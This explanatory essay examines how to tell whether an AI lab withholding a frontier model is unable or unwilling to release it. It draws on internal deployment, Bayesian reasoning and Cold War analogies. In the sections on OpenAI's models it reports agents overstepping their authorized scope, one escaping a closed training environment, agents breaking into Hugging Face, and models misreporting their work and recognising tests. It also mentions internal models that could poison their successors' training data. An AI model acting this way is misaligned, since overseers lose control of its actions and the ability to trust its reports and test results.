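# When an AI lab does not release a frontier system: telling inability from unwillingness

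## Why a missing release is hard to read

A frontier system is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. A few companies build such systems, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and people in the field call these companies labs. The labs follow one another closely, so when one releases a markedly better system, people expect the others to release an equivalent soon. If a lab doesn't, it may be withholding a comparable system or it may not have one, and outsiders may be unable to tell which for months.

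Suppose a lab has just finished testing a model well beyond anything on the market. The model is very good at finding security holes in software, and the staff disagree about whether to sell access to it. None of the lab's four main rivals has released anything like it. One manager counts this as four outside opinions against release, because competitors that capable and that keen to sell must have considered such a system and decided against it. A colleague answers that the rivals probably haven't built one yet, in which case the lab has no outside opinions and is about to decide alone. The lack of releases is consistent with both accounts and with any mixture of them, such as one rival holding back while three are behind.

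A lab deciding whether to release its own system has good reason to care whether other labs are unable or unwilling to release theirs. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, described how a risky step happens too often when many actors can each take it alone, because the most optimistic one decides for all of them. This holds even if every actor means well, and it gets worse as their number grows. A lab that is the only one inclined to release should therefore wonder whether it has misjudged.

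However, the argument concerns actors who can each take the step, and the lab does not know whether its rivals can. One of the historical cases that Bostrom and his co-authors describe has the same gap. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell no one. He did not know whether scientists elsewhere had made the same discovery, but he assumed, correctly, that they were doing similar experiments and so also had to choose between publishing it and keeping it secret.

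### From training to release

Most of the work on a frontier system happens before anyone outside the lab can see it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual stages, which overlap in practice. A developer first collects and cleans training data. In pre-training, it runs huge amounts of text, images and other material through the model, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet a product. In post-training, the developer refines the model with chosen examples and rewards for good outputs, and alternates this with testing until the model meets the specification. Engineers then add filters, tools and an interface before the developer deploys the system inside or outside the company.

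An internal model is one that a lab has trained and may use itself but has not released. A restricted release gives a model only to selected organisations or testers. A general release opens it to any paying or registered user, or publishes its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a provider may use a model in-house first and offer it to the public later, or only ever use it in-house.

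Definitions of "internal deployment" vary. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for systems that nobody outside the developing organisation can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also use it. Under this broader definition, a lab could have several internally deployed models without having any unreleased ones.

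A lab can have a model for months before releasing it. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before its release. They also cite an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the employee was right, anyone who saw in December 2022 that Anthropic had released no comparable model, and concluded that it was behind, was mistaken about its capabilities.

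Six months is also roughly the gap between competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from an essay of 30 November 2026 in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Because labs may hold a model for about as long as the gap between them, release dates alone show very little about what a lab can build. Suppose the lab with the new model finished it in March. One rival finished a comparable model in January and is still testing it, while another will finish in June. In April neither rival has released anything, and an observer who sees only release dates cannot tell which of them already has a comparable model.

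A lab can also delay a model before training begins. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026, Axios) reports Amodei's disclosure that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights from theft and to work on its alignment (how well its behaviour fits what its makers intend). If Amodei had not disclosed the delay, a later release date would have looked like ordinary slowness.

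Even with the announcement, outsiders have to take the dates on trust. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. But the post accepts that the company did move something, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

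A release can also mislead outsiders about how good a lab's best model is. One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected labs to train a large base model but not sell it, because it would cost too much to run and competitors could copy it through its outputs. The lab would instead use it to train cheaper models for customers through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The public would see only the small model. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected labs to deploy them publicly. These are forecasts from a small sample, but if the half who expected internal use are right, the best public model will become a worse guide to the best model labs have.

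Labs also have ordinary business reasons to say little. Charnock and colleagues mention that details about computing resources and model families could alert competitors to a new pre-training run well before release. Outsiders who are given access may not be allowed to rank what they find, or may not want to. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation organisation METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, which the lab with four silent rivals would need.

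"Anything like it" is also a matter of judgment. In *AI #197*, from early December 2026, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but said it had taken steps back in many forms of usefulness, and he was still mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A rival may have matched a new model in the ability that worries the model's makers, such as finding security holes, even if the rival's public products look unremarkable.

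### Ability, danger and responsibility

People draw different conclusions from a missing release, often without separating them. They may conclude something about whether the lab could release such a system now. They may also conclude that the lab considers the system too dangerous, or that the lab is responsible and deserves credit for its restraint and perhaps some trust in future.

A lab's ability is hard to judge even when the lab talks about it. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models in its labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* inferred that a significant improvement was unlikely in the near future. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, took her statement as confirmation that the technology had plateaued, and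 accused OpenAI of bluffing. Later that year OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, and the *International AI Safety Report* highlights its improvement in mathematics. Murati's statement may have been entirely accurate in June, but it described what OpenAI had then and could not support a forecast of what the company would have by winter.

A missing release can suggest that a lab considers a system dangerous only if the lab decided not to release it. A lab that has no such system, and could not have one ready, has not made that decision, so the missing release is not evidence of how it judges the risk. Its staff may well have opinions about such systems, and may have published them. In that case, the publications are the evidence, and the missing release adds nothing to them.

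Even a lab that has a finished system can hold it back for reasons unrelated to danger. Stix and colleagues describe two. A system that can do the work of AI researchers, the scarcest and most expensive staff a lab has, may be worth more to the lab in-house than on sale. Keeping the system off the market also keeps it out of competitors' hands. The running costs and the risk of copying that the interviewed researcher mentioned are also possible reasons. If all four rivals had the system and held it back for such reasons, the manager in the example would be right that they had chosen not to release it, but wrong to take that as a warning.

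A lab deserves credit for holding back a system only if it had one to release. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. A company without a lead could not have made that sacrifice, so anyone checking the claim has to begin with what Anthropic was able to release and when. The next step is to examine motive. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced into a decision in ways that are not obvious.

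A lab that withholds a model from customers may still use it internally every day. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model used in a lab's own research could, if misaligned or compromised, insert vulnerabilities into code or poison the training data of its successors. A lab might therefore judge the danger to the public correctly and decline to release a model, but still handle it irresponsibly in its own work.

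An observer who is wrong about a lab's ability to release a frontier system will usually misread what the missing release means. Someone who mistakes a lagging lab for a cautious one will wrongly conclude that the lab judged a release to be dangerous, and will give it credit it hasn't earned. If the lab is in fact cautious and the observer thinks it is merely behind, the observer will miss a real warning.

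### Who has to guess, and what a wrong guess costs

A rival lab can misread a missing release in two ways. The lab in the example may shelve a useful model because it wrongly believes the four others decided against releasing one, and lose the revenue and whatever good the model would have done. Or it may decide that the others are behind, and release something that four competent teams had examined and rejected. The second mistake looks worse if the system is dangerous, because a general release is difficult to reverse, and impossible to reverse once the weights are public.

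Governments face the same uncertainty, though they have some legal powers to reduce it. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit summaries every quarter. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for model reports that describe how a developer uses a model. Charnock and colleagues object that neither text specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments. A government that mistakes a lab's silence for inability may be unprepared for a capability that already exists in a data centre on its territory. If it mistakes inability for restraint, it may rely on labs to restrain themselves before any of them has had a capability to withhold.

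Legislators sometimes have little information beyond press reports. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Representative Greg Casar responded that the American people deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* includes both reactions.

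Investors need to know whether a late model means postponed sales or a company that has fallen behind, and the sums involved are large. Anthropic's stock market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, and had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The shares rose by about 7% on the morning when the training delay and a pause in the general release of new frontier models made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that same day, so the rise does not by itself show that investors saw strength in the delay. Tech Trenches, who reports the rise, declines to say how much of it the essay explains.

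The public has the least information and no say in the decision. When a product causes visible harm, outside criticism often brings improvements, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how this check disappears when a system stays in-house. The paper also calls internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment, because what a company does with its internal systems today determines which products appear later, and when. People who assume that a silent lab has no frontier system have no reason to ask what it is doing with its models. And if they credit a lab with restraint when it was only behind, they may trust it more when it does have a system to withhold.

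## Inability, unwillingness and the cases between them

The manager who counted four opinions against release assumed that the four rivals were holding something back. In *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright wrote that an agent forbears to do something on a given occasion if and only if it can do it but does not. A lab without a frontier system therefore does not forbear to release one, just as someone without a car does not forbear to drive to work.

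This definition is deliberately weak, since it covers agents who have never thought about acting or do not know they could. Von Wright also described stronger kinds of forbearance, in which the agent knows it can do the thing and decides against it, perhaps despite being tempted. People who praise a lab's restraint usually mean a strong kind, in which the company knows it could sell the model and would like the money, but keeps the model off the market anyway.

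John Locke had separated willingness from ability much earlier, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (II.xxi). He imagined that someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person he longs to see. The man wakes, is delighted with the company and stays, without knowing that the door is locked. Locke held that the man stays voluntarily, because he prefers staying to leaving, but that he isn't free to leave. Because he can't leave, he does not forbear to leave by von Wright's definition.

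Suppose a lab promises never to release a system that can break into any widely used program, but could not build such a system anyway. If the lab wrongly believes it could, it is like Locke's man, who chooses to stay in a room he does not know is locked. Its promise is sincere and shows an observer something about its preferences, but the lab is not holding anything back. Most labs, though, have a fair idea of what they can build. A lab that knows it cannot build the system gives up nothing by promising not to release it, and a lab that meant to break the promise could make it just as easily.

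Locke's man may still deserve some credit for staying. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be morally responsible for what they do even when they could not have done otherwise, as long as the obstacle played no part in why they acted. The lock played no part in the man's decision to stay. By the same reasoning, a lab that believes it could release a frontier system, and sincerely resolves not to, may deserve credit for its resolve, but that resolve is not evidence of how dangerous the system would be.

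### Could it have, and would it have?

Inability means that a lab could not have released such a system at that time even if it had wanted to. Unwillingness means that the lab could have released the system and chose not to, for whatever reason. To tell them apart, an observer has to answer two questions about things that did not happen. The ability question is whether the lab could have released the system had it been willing. The willingness question is whether it would have released the system had it been able. Together they give four combinations:

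| | Would have released, if able | Would not have released, even if able |
|---|---|---|
| **Could have released, if willing** | The lab releases the system | Unwillingness: the lab has the system and holds it back |
| **Could not have released, even if willing** | Inability: the lab is behind and would sell the system if it had one | Inability with reluctance: the lab is behind and would not sell the system anyway |

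Three of the four combinations of ability and willingness look the same from outside, because no model is released. Suppose that one of the four rivals has a comparable model and has decided to keep it in-house. Two others are still training theirs and intend to sell them as soon as they are finished. The fourth is a year behind and has published a policy against selling models this good at finding security holes. The manager counted four refusals, but only the first rival has a comparable model to withhold.

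In ordinary speech, the rival with the policy is both unable and unwilling. It counts as a case of inability because it would have released nothing even if it had dropped the policy. However, it would also have released nothing if it had acquired the model and kept the policy, so either its lag or its policy alone would explain the missing release. People can easily misunderstand each other about such a lab, because its staff can truthfully say that they would never sell such a model while a critic truthfully says that the lab has none to sell.

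Whether a lab is willing to release a frontier system is often harder to judge than whether it is able to, even for the lab's own staff. A lab that is behind doesn't yet have the system, so it hasn't seen the test results or sales forecasts. Alarming results might make it more cautious than it expects to be, or the prospect of revenue might make it less so. Its stated intentions are therefore predictions of how it would act under pressures it hasn't yet faced.

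The reason a rival lab has not released a model can also change without any visible sign. A lab that will finish its model in June is unable to release it in April. If it finishes on schedule and then decides to keep the model in-house, it is now able but unwilling to release it, and outsiders see no release in either month.

### Where ability runs out

A lab can fall short at several points between wanting a frontier system and offering it to customers. The most basic obstacle is a lack of computing power (compute), data or know-how. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had never been money but bans on shipments of advanced chips. A lab in that position may know which model it wants to train but be unable to train it.

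A lab with enough chips can still have a disappointing training run. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had delayed Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. The unreleased model in such a case may have been expensive, but it is not a frontier system. Outsiders who know only that it exists may mistake the delay for restraint.

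The case is less clear when a lab has an excellent model that costs too much to serve. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and uses 40,000 to serve customers and 60,000 for research. If a new model replaces the old one and needs 70,000 chips to meet demand, the lab can release it by taking 30,000 chips from research. If it prefers not to, it is unwilling rather than unable. If the new model needs 150,000 chips, the lab cannot meet demand at the usual price, but it could still raise the price or ration use until demand fits the chips it has. Cost therefore makes a general release unattractive far more often than it makes one impossible, and a lab that calls a model too expensive to release has usually made a commercial choice. Some observers have suggested that the real reason Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model was a shortage of compute.

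A lab may also have a working model that it could afford to serve but cannot make safe enough to release. This is the hardest case to classify, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, discussed below, is an example.

The final case is chosen inability, in which a lab cannot build a system because it earlier decided not to acquire the means. When Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, it gave up the ability to release that model on the original schedule. On the original release date, Anthropic could not have released the model even if it were willing, but it might well have been able to if it had been willing since November. A question about ability therefore needs to specify both when the release would have happened and when the willingness would have had to begin.

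OpenAI made a similar but shorter-lived choice in late September 2026, when it paused training of its most capable models after an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) got onto the internet from a supposedly closed training environment. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on 1 October. Under a new restriction described in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, frontier models get no internet access during training until the company is satisfied with its safeguards. If some skills are hard to learn without the live web, OpenAI has chosen for now to train its models less effectively in those skills.

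A lab that underestimated how many chips it would need has made a mistake, so its inability is not chosen in this sense. Chosen inability doesn't always come from concern about danger, since a lab may decline to buy chips because they cost too much. Someone else can also impose inability on a lab. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, as Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* mentions. If the court had agreed, OpenAI might have missed later releases for a reason other than lag or restraint, though outsiders could have learned of that reason from the order.

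### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model existed, and Engadget reports that it was going to appear in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI may have had some version of it for several weeks. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the previous model, said that GPT-6.1 already existed and could be "trained largely within a week".

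In a statement explaining the decision, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorization, or on how it told users about the work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could carry on with a task without asking the user's permission, and that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. In internal tests it also gave false accounts of what it had and had not done, according to Engadget, which relayed the *Wall Street Journal*'s original report.

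The same model was better than its predecessors at avoiding what OpenAI calls laziness, which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain told CBS News that there was a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. One possible reason is that training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles should help it finish more tasks, but may also lead it to bypass obstacles that are there on purpose, such as a login page. OpenAI could perhaps have met its standard on scope by accepting a lazier model, but it did not yet have a version of GPT-6.1 that was both persistent enough and good enough at staying within scope.

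OpenAI had reported much better results for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on staying within its authorized scope. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This suggests that GPT-6.1 failed at something OpenAI had recently done well, and that the company did not simply lack the know-how, although a perfect score on one test doesn't show that a model will respect limits everywhere.

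Outside experts mostly approved. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected their comments for journalists the next day. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called it great news that companies would stop a release when safety tests fell short, but he wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared might not remove the cause. Denis Newman-Griffis, of the University of Sheffield, called the decision one small step and asked for regulation led by governments rather than AI companies.

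Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people even debated the matter. Nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a vehicle knowing that its brakes sometimes fail, he said. But he added that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

His comparison also shows why the case is hard to classify. A carmaker with unreliable brakes has a car it could sell, but it has not managed to build the car it meant to sell. Similarly, whether OpenAI was unwilling or unable to release GPT-6.1 Astra depends on how one describes the system. OpenAI could have released the model as it stood but was unwilling to, and it was unable to release a version that met its own standard because it had none.

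Both descriptions are accurate, but unwillingness is the better label because OpenAI set the standard itself and could have lowered it within a day. It could not have produced a better model that quickly, just as a lab without chips could not have obtained them that quickly. The label should also name the standard, as in "OpenAI was unwilling to release a model that broke its rules on scope and reporting." Saying only that "OpenAI was unwilling to release a frontier model" would be misleading.

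OpenAI's next steps support the narrower statement. Beaumont's early report for the Associated Press, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay, while Engadget called it a cancellation and said that later versions of GPT-6 would use the same base model. OpenAI planned to find the cause of the faults and correct them with reinforcement learning. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 probably shares GPT-6.1's base model, given what OpenAI had said. So OpenAI cancelled one version, but the effect on customers was closer to a delay.

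*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new Astra as OpenAI's frontier model for the hardest projects. As thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it was also the first model OpenAI released that met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's safety framework. So OpenAI had not decided in September that models at this level were too dangerous to sell. A rival that read the decision that way and shelved its own model would have learned of its mistake within two months.

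It is less clear whether OpenAI fixed the faults it had objected to. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". According to passages thezvi quotes from the card, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have been much better at reporting than GPT-6.1 and still worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI may have accepted in November a fault it had rejected in September. Outsiders would need results for all three models on the same tests to know which explanation is right.

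Even those results might make the newer model look better than it is. The card also reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could recognise when it was being tested, and thezvi expects test results to become more misleading over time for this reason. He concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

### Motives other than danger

Risk-based restraint is unwillingness to release a system because the lab judges that release would be too dangerous. By OpenAI's account, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason. But a model that misreports its work is also a worse product. A business that asks an agent to update its customer records needs to know which records the agent changed, so OpenAI might have held the model back for its reputation alone.

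Other commercial motives have nothing to do with a fault in the model. The best available source on what researchers think these motives will be is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), the interview study whose participant expected labs to keep their largest base models off the market. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left them, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

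Of the 20 who answered clearly, ten expected labs to keep research-capable models internal, four expected public release, and six gave more nuanced answers, for instance that it would vary by company. The paper's abstract reports that 17 of 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. This count may be higher because the abstract's claim is looser than the one in the main text.

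Competitive advantage was the most common argument for keeping models internal, mentioned in 12 interviews. A lab that sells a model capable of AI research also speeds up its competitors' research. Ten participants mentioned limited compute. Chips that are serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. One former frontier-company researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1,000,000 in AI researchers' salaries. If so, selling access would be the better deal only if customers paid more than $1,000,000 to use the same chips.

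Six interviews contained a motive that Field and colleagues label "Security / Avoiding Diffusion". It includes the worry that other people would use the technology irresponsibly, which would be a reason for risk-based restraint, and the worry that competitors would reverse-engineer the model or copy it by distillation, making it less valuable. A lab that cites "security" as its reason for withholding a model could mean either, and only the worry about misuse concerns danger to the public.

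A lab that fears its model will be copied may still release it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with stronger protections against unauthorized distillation, according to the system card that thezvi quotes. The risk of copying is a good reason to withhold a model only if the lab thinks such protections will fail, or that even a partial copy would help a competitor too much.

Participants also gave reasons why labs would release their models. Financial pressure came up in ten interviews, about as often as limited compute. A startup founder said that labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue, and that "holding a model back is expensive". A frontier-company researcher thought labs would gain more by trading with the rest of the world than by trying to automate everything themselves, because they know so little about fields other than AI. If both are right, few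 labs will withhold a finished frontier model for long, and a long period without a release will more often mean inability.

These counts show how many interviews contained an argument, not how many people found it decisive. The sample was not random, and ten participants came through recommendations or the authors' professional contacts. The first author developed the categories alone, and the team used Anthropic's model Claude to help sort participants by position. Since the answers are forecasts, the study gives a useful list of motives to consider when a lab does not release a system, but it cannot show which motive explains a particular case.

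Commercial timing can explain shorter delays. A lab might wait until it can serve a model more cheaply, or until an announcement will attract the most attention. Bloomberg pointed out that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared just days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The report doesn't show that OpenAI chose the date for either reason. But a company could easily hold a finished model for two weeks to get such a date, and outsiders would see only a slightly late release.

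When a lab has several motives for withholding a system, it helps to ask whether it would have released the system if it had judged it safe. Suppose a rival with a comparable model thinks the model is too dangerous to sell and also expects to lose money on every customer. It would have withheld the model for financial reasons alone, so the danger did not change its decision. The rival still judged the model dangerous, and that matters to anyone asking which able rivals should count as votes against release. But because it expected no profit from release, its restraint does not show how much revenue it would give up for safety. A rival would have shown that if it had withheld the same model despite expecting it to be highly profitable.

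## How much a missing release proves about ability

The lab with four silent rivals needs to estimate the chance that each has a comparable model. Some of the evidence predates the silence. A rival may own many chips and have kept up with every advance so far, or it may have trailed the others for years. Let *a* be the probability that an observer would give to the rival's being able, based on such evidence and before considering whether it has released anything. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, then shows how much the missing release should change *a*.

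### The basic formula

Suppose an observer expects 50 of 100 labs to be able to release a certain frontier system, so *a* is 0.5. Suppose also that an able lab has a 0.2 chance, *h*, of holding the system back, for whatever reason. Then 40 of the able labs release the system and 10 hold it back. The 50 unable labs do not release it. Of the 60 labs without a release, 10, or about 17%, are able to release the system.

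The same reasoning works for any *a* and *h*. Able labs that hold back make up a share *ah* of all labs, and unable labs make up 1 − *a*, so:

chance that a lab is able, given no release = *ah* / (*ah* + 1 − *a*)

| Chance of ability beforehand (*a*) | Chance that an able lab holds back (*h*) | Chance of ability given no release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 44% |

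An observer who was 90% sure of a rival's ability should still think, after seeing no release, that the rival probably has the system. If able labs usually hold back, a missing release lowers a 50% estimate of ability only to 44%.

The formula is easier to follow in odds, meaning the chance that the lab is able divided by the chance that it isn't. A missing release multiplies these odds by *h*, because an unable lab is certain to release nothing and an able lab releases nothing with probability *h*. Since *h* can't exceed 1, a missing release can never raise the estimate of ability in this model. If *h* is 1, the estimate stays the same. A lab's reputation for caution is a reason to lower the estimate less than for another lab, but not to raise it. People sometimes do raise it, reasoning that a cautious lab must have something remarkable in-house because it has released so little.

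The manager in the example assumed that all four rivals had the system. If each has a prior chance of 0.5 and an *h* of 0.2, and they are independent, there is a one in 1,296 chance that all four are able and a 48% chance that none is. Real labs are not independent, because they buy similar chips, hire each other's staff and read the same papers. They may also hold back for the same reason. In the extreme case where the four are always able or unable together, and always release or hold back together, they count as a single lab, and the manager's assumption still has only a 17% chance of being right.

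These results depend heavily on *h*, which outsiders know least about. They can count releases, but different combinations of *h* and *a* can produce the same count. Suppose that 60% of labs have released nothing comparable. This would happen if half of all labs were able and a fifth of those held back, or if 80% were able and half of those held back. Of the labs without a comparable release, 17% have the system in the first case and 67% in the second.

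To estimate *h* directly, an observer would need a list of able labs that held back, but outsiders learn of such labs only when somebody discloses the model later, as happened with GPT-4, which spent six months in-house. A record drawn from ordinary products could also mislead, because a lab that almost never holds back a chatbot might hold back half of its models that are very good at finding security holes. With a prior of 0.5 that a lab is able, the probability that it is able after a missing release is 5% if *h* is 0.05 and 33% if *h* is 0.5.

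### Longer silences

A week without a release is much weaker evidence of inability than a year without one, so *h* has to shrink as time passes. Suppose an able lab has a 20% chance of releasing its system in any given month. The chance that it has released nothing is then 80% after one month, 26% after six and 7% after twelve. With these values for *h*, a 50% prior that the lab is able falls to about 21% after six months without a release and to about 6% after twelve.

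Economists use the same formula to study research races. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, Song and Zhao (2018) modelled two firms that must solve an innovative first stage before they can develop a product. Neither firm knows whether that stage is solvable. If both would announce a success immediately, each firm's confidence that the stage is solvable falls according to the basic formula, where *h* is now the chance that both would have failed so far even if the stage were solvable.

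But in the only symmetric equilibrium, a firm that solves the stage early discloses the solution to secure the reward, while a firm that solves it later keeps quiet because its rival is becoming discouraged and may soon quit the race. From then on, silence is weaker evidence of failure, because the silent firm may be hiding a success. If AI labs behave at all like this, assuming a constant 20% a month overstates what a long silence proves, because a lab that finishes late may be more inclined to hide its success.

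Assuming a constant release rate is also wrong if some able labs have decided never to release. Suppose a fifth of able labs have made that decision and the rest release at a rate of 20% a month. The estimate then falls from 50% to 29% after six months and 20% after twelve, and eventually levels off at 17%. By then, nearly all the able labs that meant to release have done so, leaving only the unable labs and those that decided never to release.

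The calculation so far has treated ability as fixed, but a lab can become able during the silence. Suppose an unable lab has a 5% chance each month of becoming able, and able labs again release at 20% a month. Starting from 50%, the estimated probability that the lab is able falls to 35% after six silent months and 26% after twelve, and settles near 21%. It levels off because releases remove able labs from the silent group while other silent labs become able, and the two effects on the estimate eventually balance.

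Under these assumptions, the estimated chance that a rival has the system can rise even while the rival stays silent. If a rival certainly couldn't release the system a year ago and has been silent ever since, the chance that it has the system now is 19%. The estimate rises because time has passed, and the silence limits the rise. Someone who knew only that a year had passed would put the chance at 46%, and learning that the rival had been silent should lower it to 19%.

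A missing release is much weaker evidence of inability if labs catch up quickly and hold their models for a long time. Suppose a lagging lab takes four months on average to catch up, in line with the gap Amodei described, and an able lab holds its model for an average of six, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. If the monthly chances of catching up and of releasing are constant and match these averages, a rival that was unable in January and has released nothing by July has a 69% chance of being able. If able labs hold their models for only two months on average, the chance is 31%. Neither figure is very reliable, because GPT-4 is a single, old case, but the difference between them shows how much the estimate depends on how long labs currently hold their models.

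### When silence suggests ability

A missing release is evidence against ability because a lab without a system has nothing to release. Other kinds of silence can be evidence of ability. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then serving in the air force at Voronezh, went to the university library to look for responses to his discovery, with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium sometimes splits on its own. He found that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics, and concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own nuclear research programme. The New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* confirms that he was right about the secret project.

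Flyorov's inference worked because physicists without a secret project would normally have kept publishing. In general, silence multiplies the odds that a secret exists by the chance of silence if it exists, divided by the chance of silence if it doesn't. For a missing release, the chance of silence without a secret is 1, because a lab without a system cannot release one. For missing papers, that chance may be small. Suppose Flyorov initially thought there was a 10% chance that the Americans had a secret project. If the papers had a 90% chance of disappearing with such a project and a 5% chance without one, their disappearance would raise his estimate to 67%.

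The other reasons matter a great deal, especially in wartime. Many American physicists had moved to radar, and the war could have disrupted journals and the post. If Flyorov had put the chance of silence for reasons like these at 30% instead of 5%, his estimate would have risen only to 25%.

A Soviet fission paper from the same period went unpublished for a reason other than secrecy. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton wrote several papers between 1939 and 1941 on the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction. In one, they calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material, but Germany's invasion in June 1941 prevented its publication, as Holloway recounts for the Nuclear Museum. An American who noticed that Soviet fission papers had stopped, and reasoned as Flyorov did, would have wrongly suspected a secret bomb project.

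Flyorov's evidence also didn't show that the Americans could already build a bomb. It suggested that they were working on one, but they were then still months from their first chain reaction and more than three years from their first test. It is also unclear whether his letter alone would have changed Soviet policy. Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained the Maud Report, in which a British scientific committee concluded that an atom bomb was feasible. The report was far more direct evidence than a gap in the journals. According to Holloway, it almost certainly came from John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in Britain.

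To reason like Flyorov about an AI lab, an observer needs something that the lab would have kept producing if it had no secret. One example would be a research team that published every few months on finding security holes, then stopped while its colleagues in other fields carried on. General silence about methods is much weaker evidence, because where companies routinely keep such details private, a lab with nothing special to hide is silent too. OpenAI, for example, left GPT-4's size and architecture out of its 2023 technical report, citing both competition and safety.

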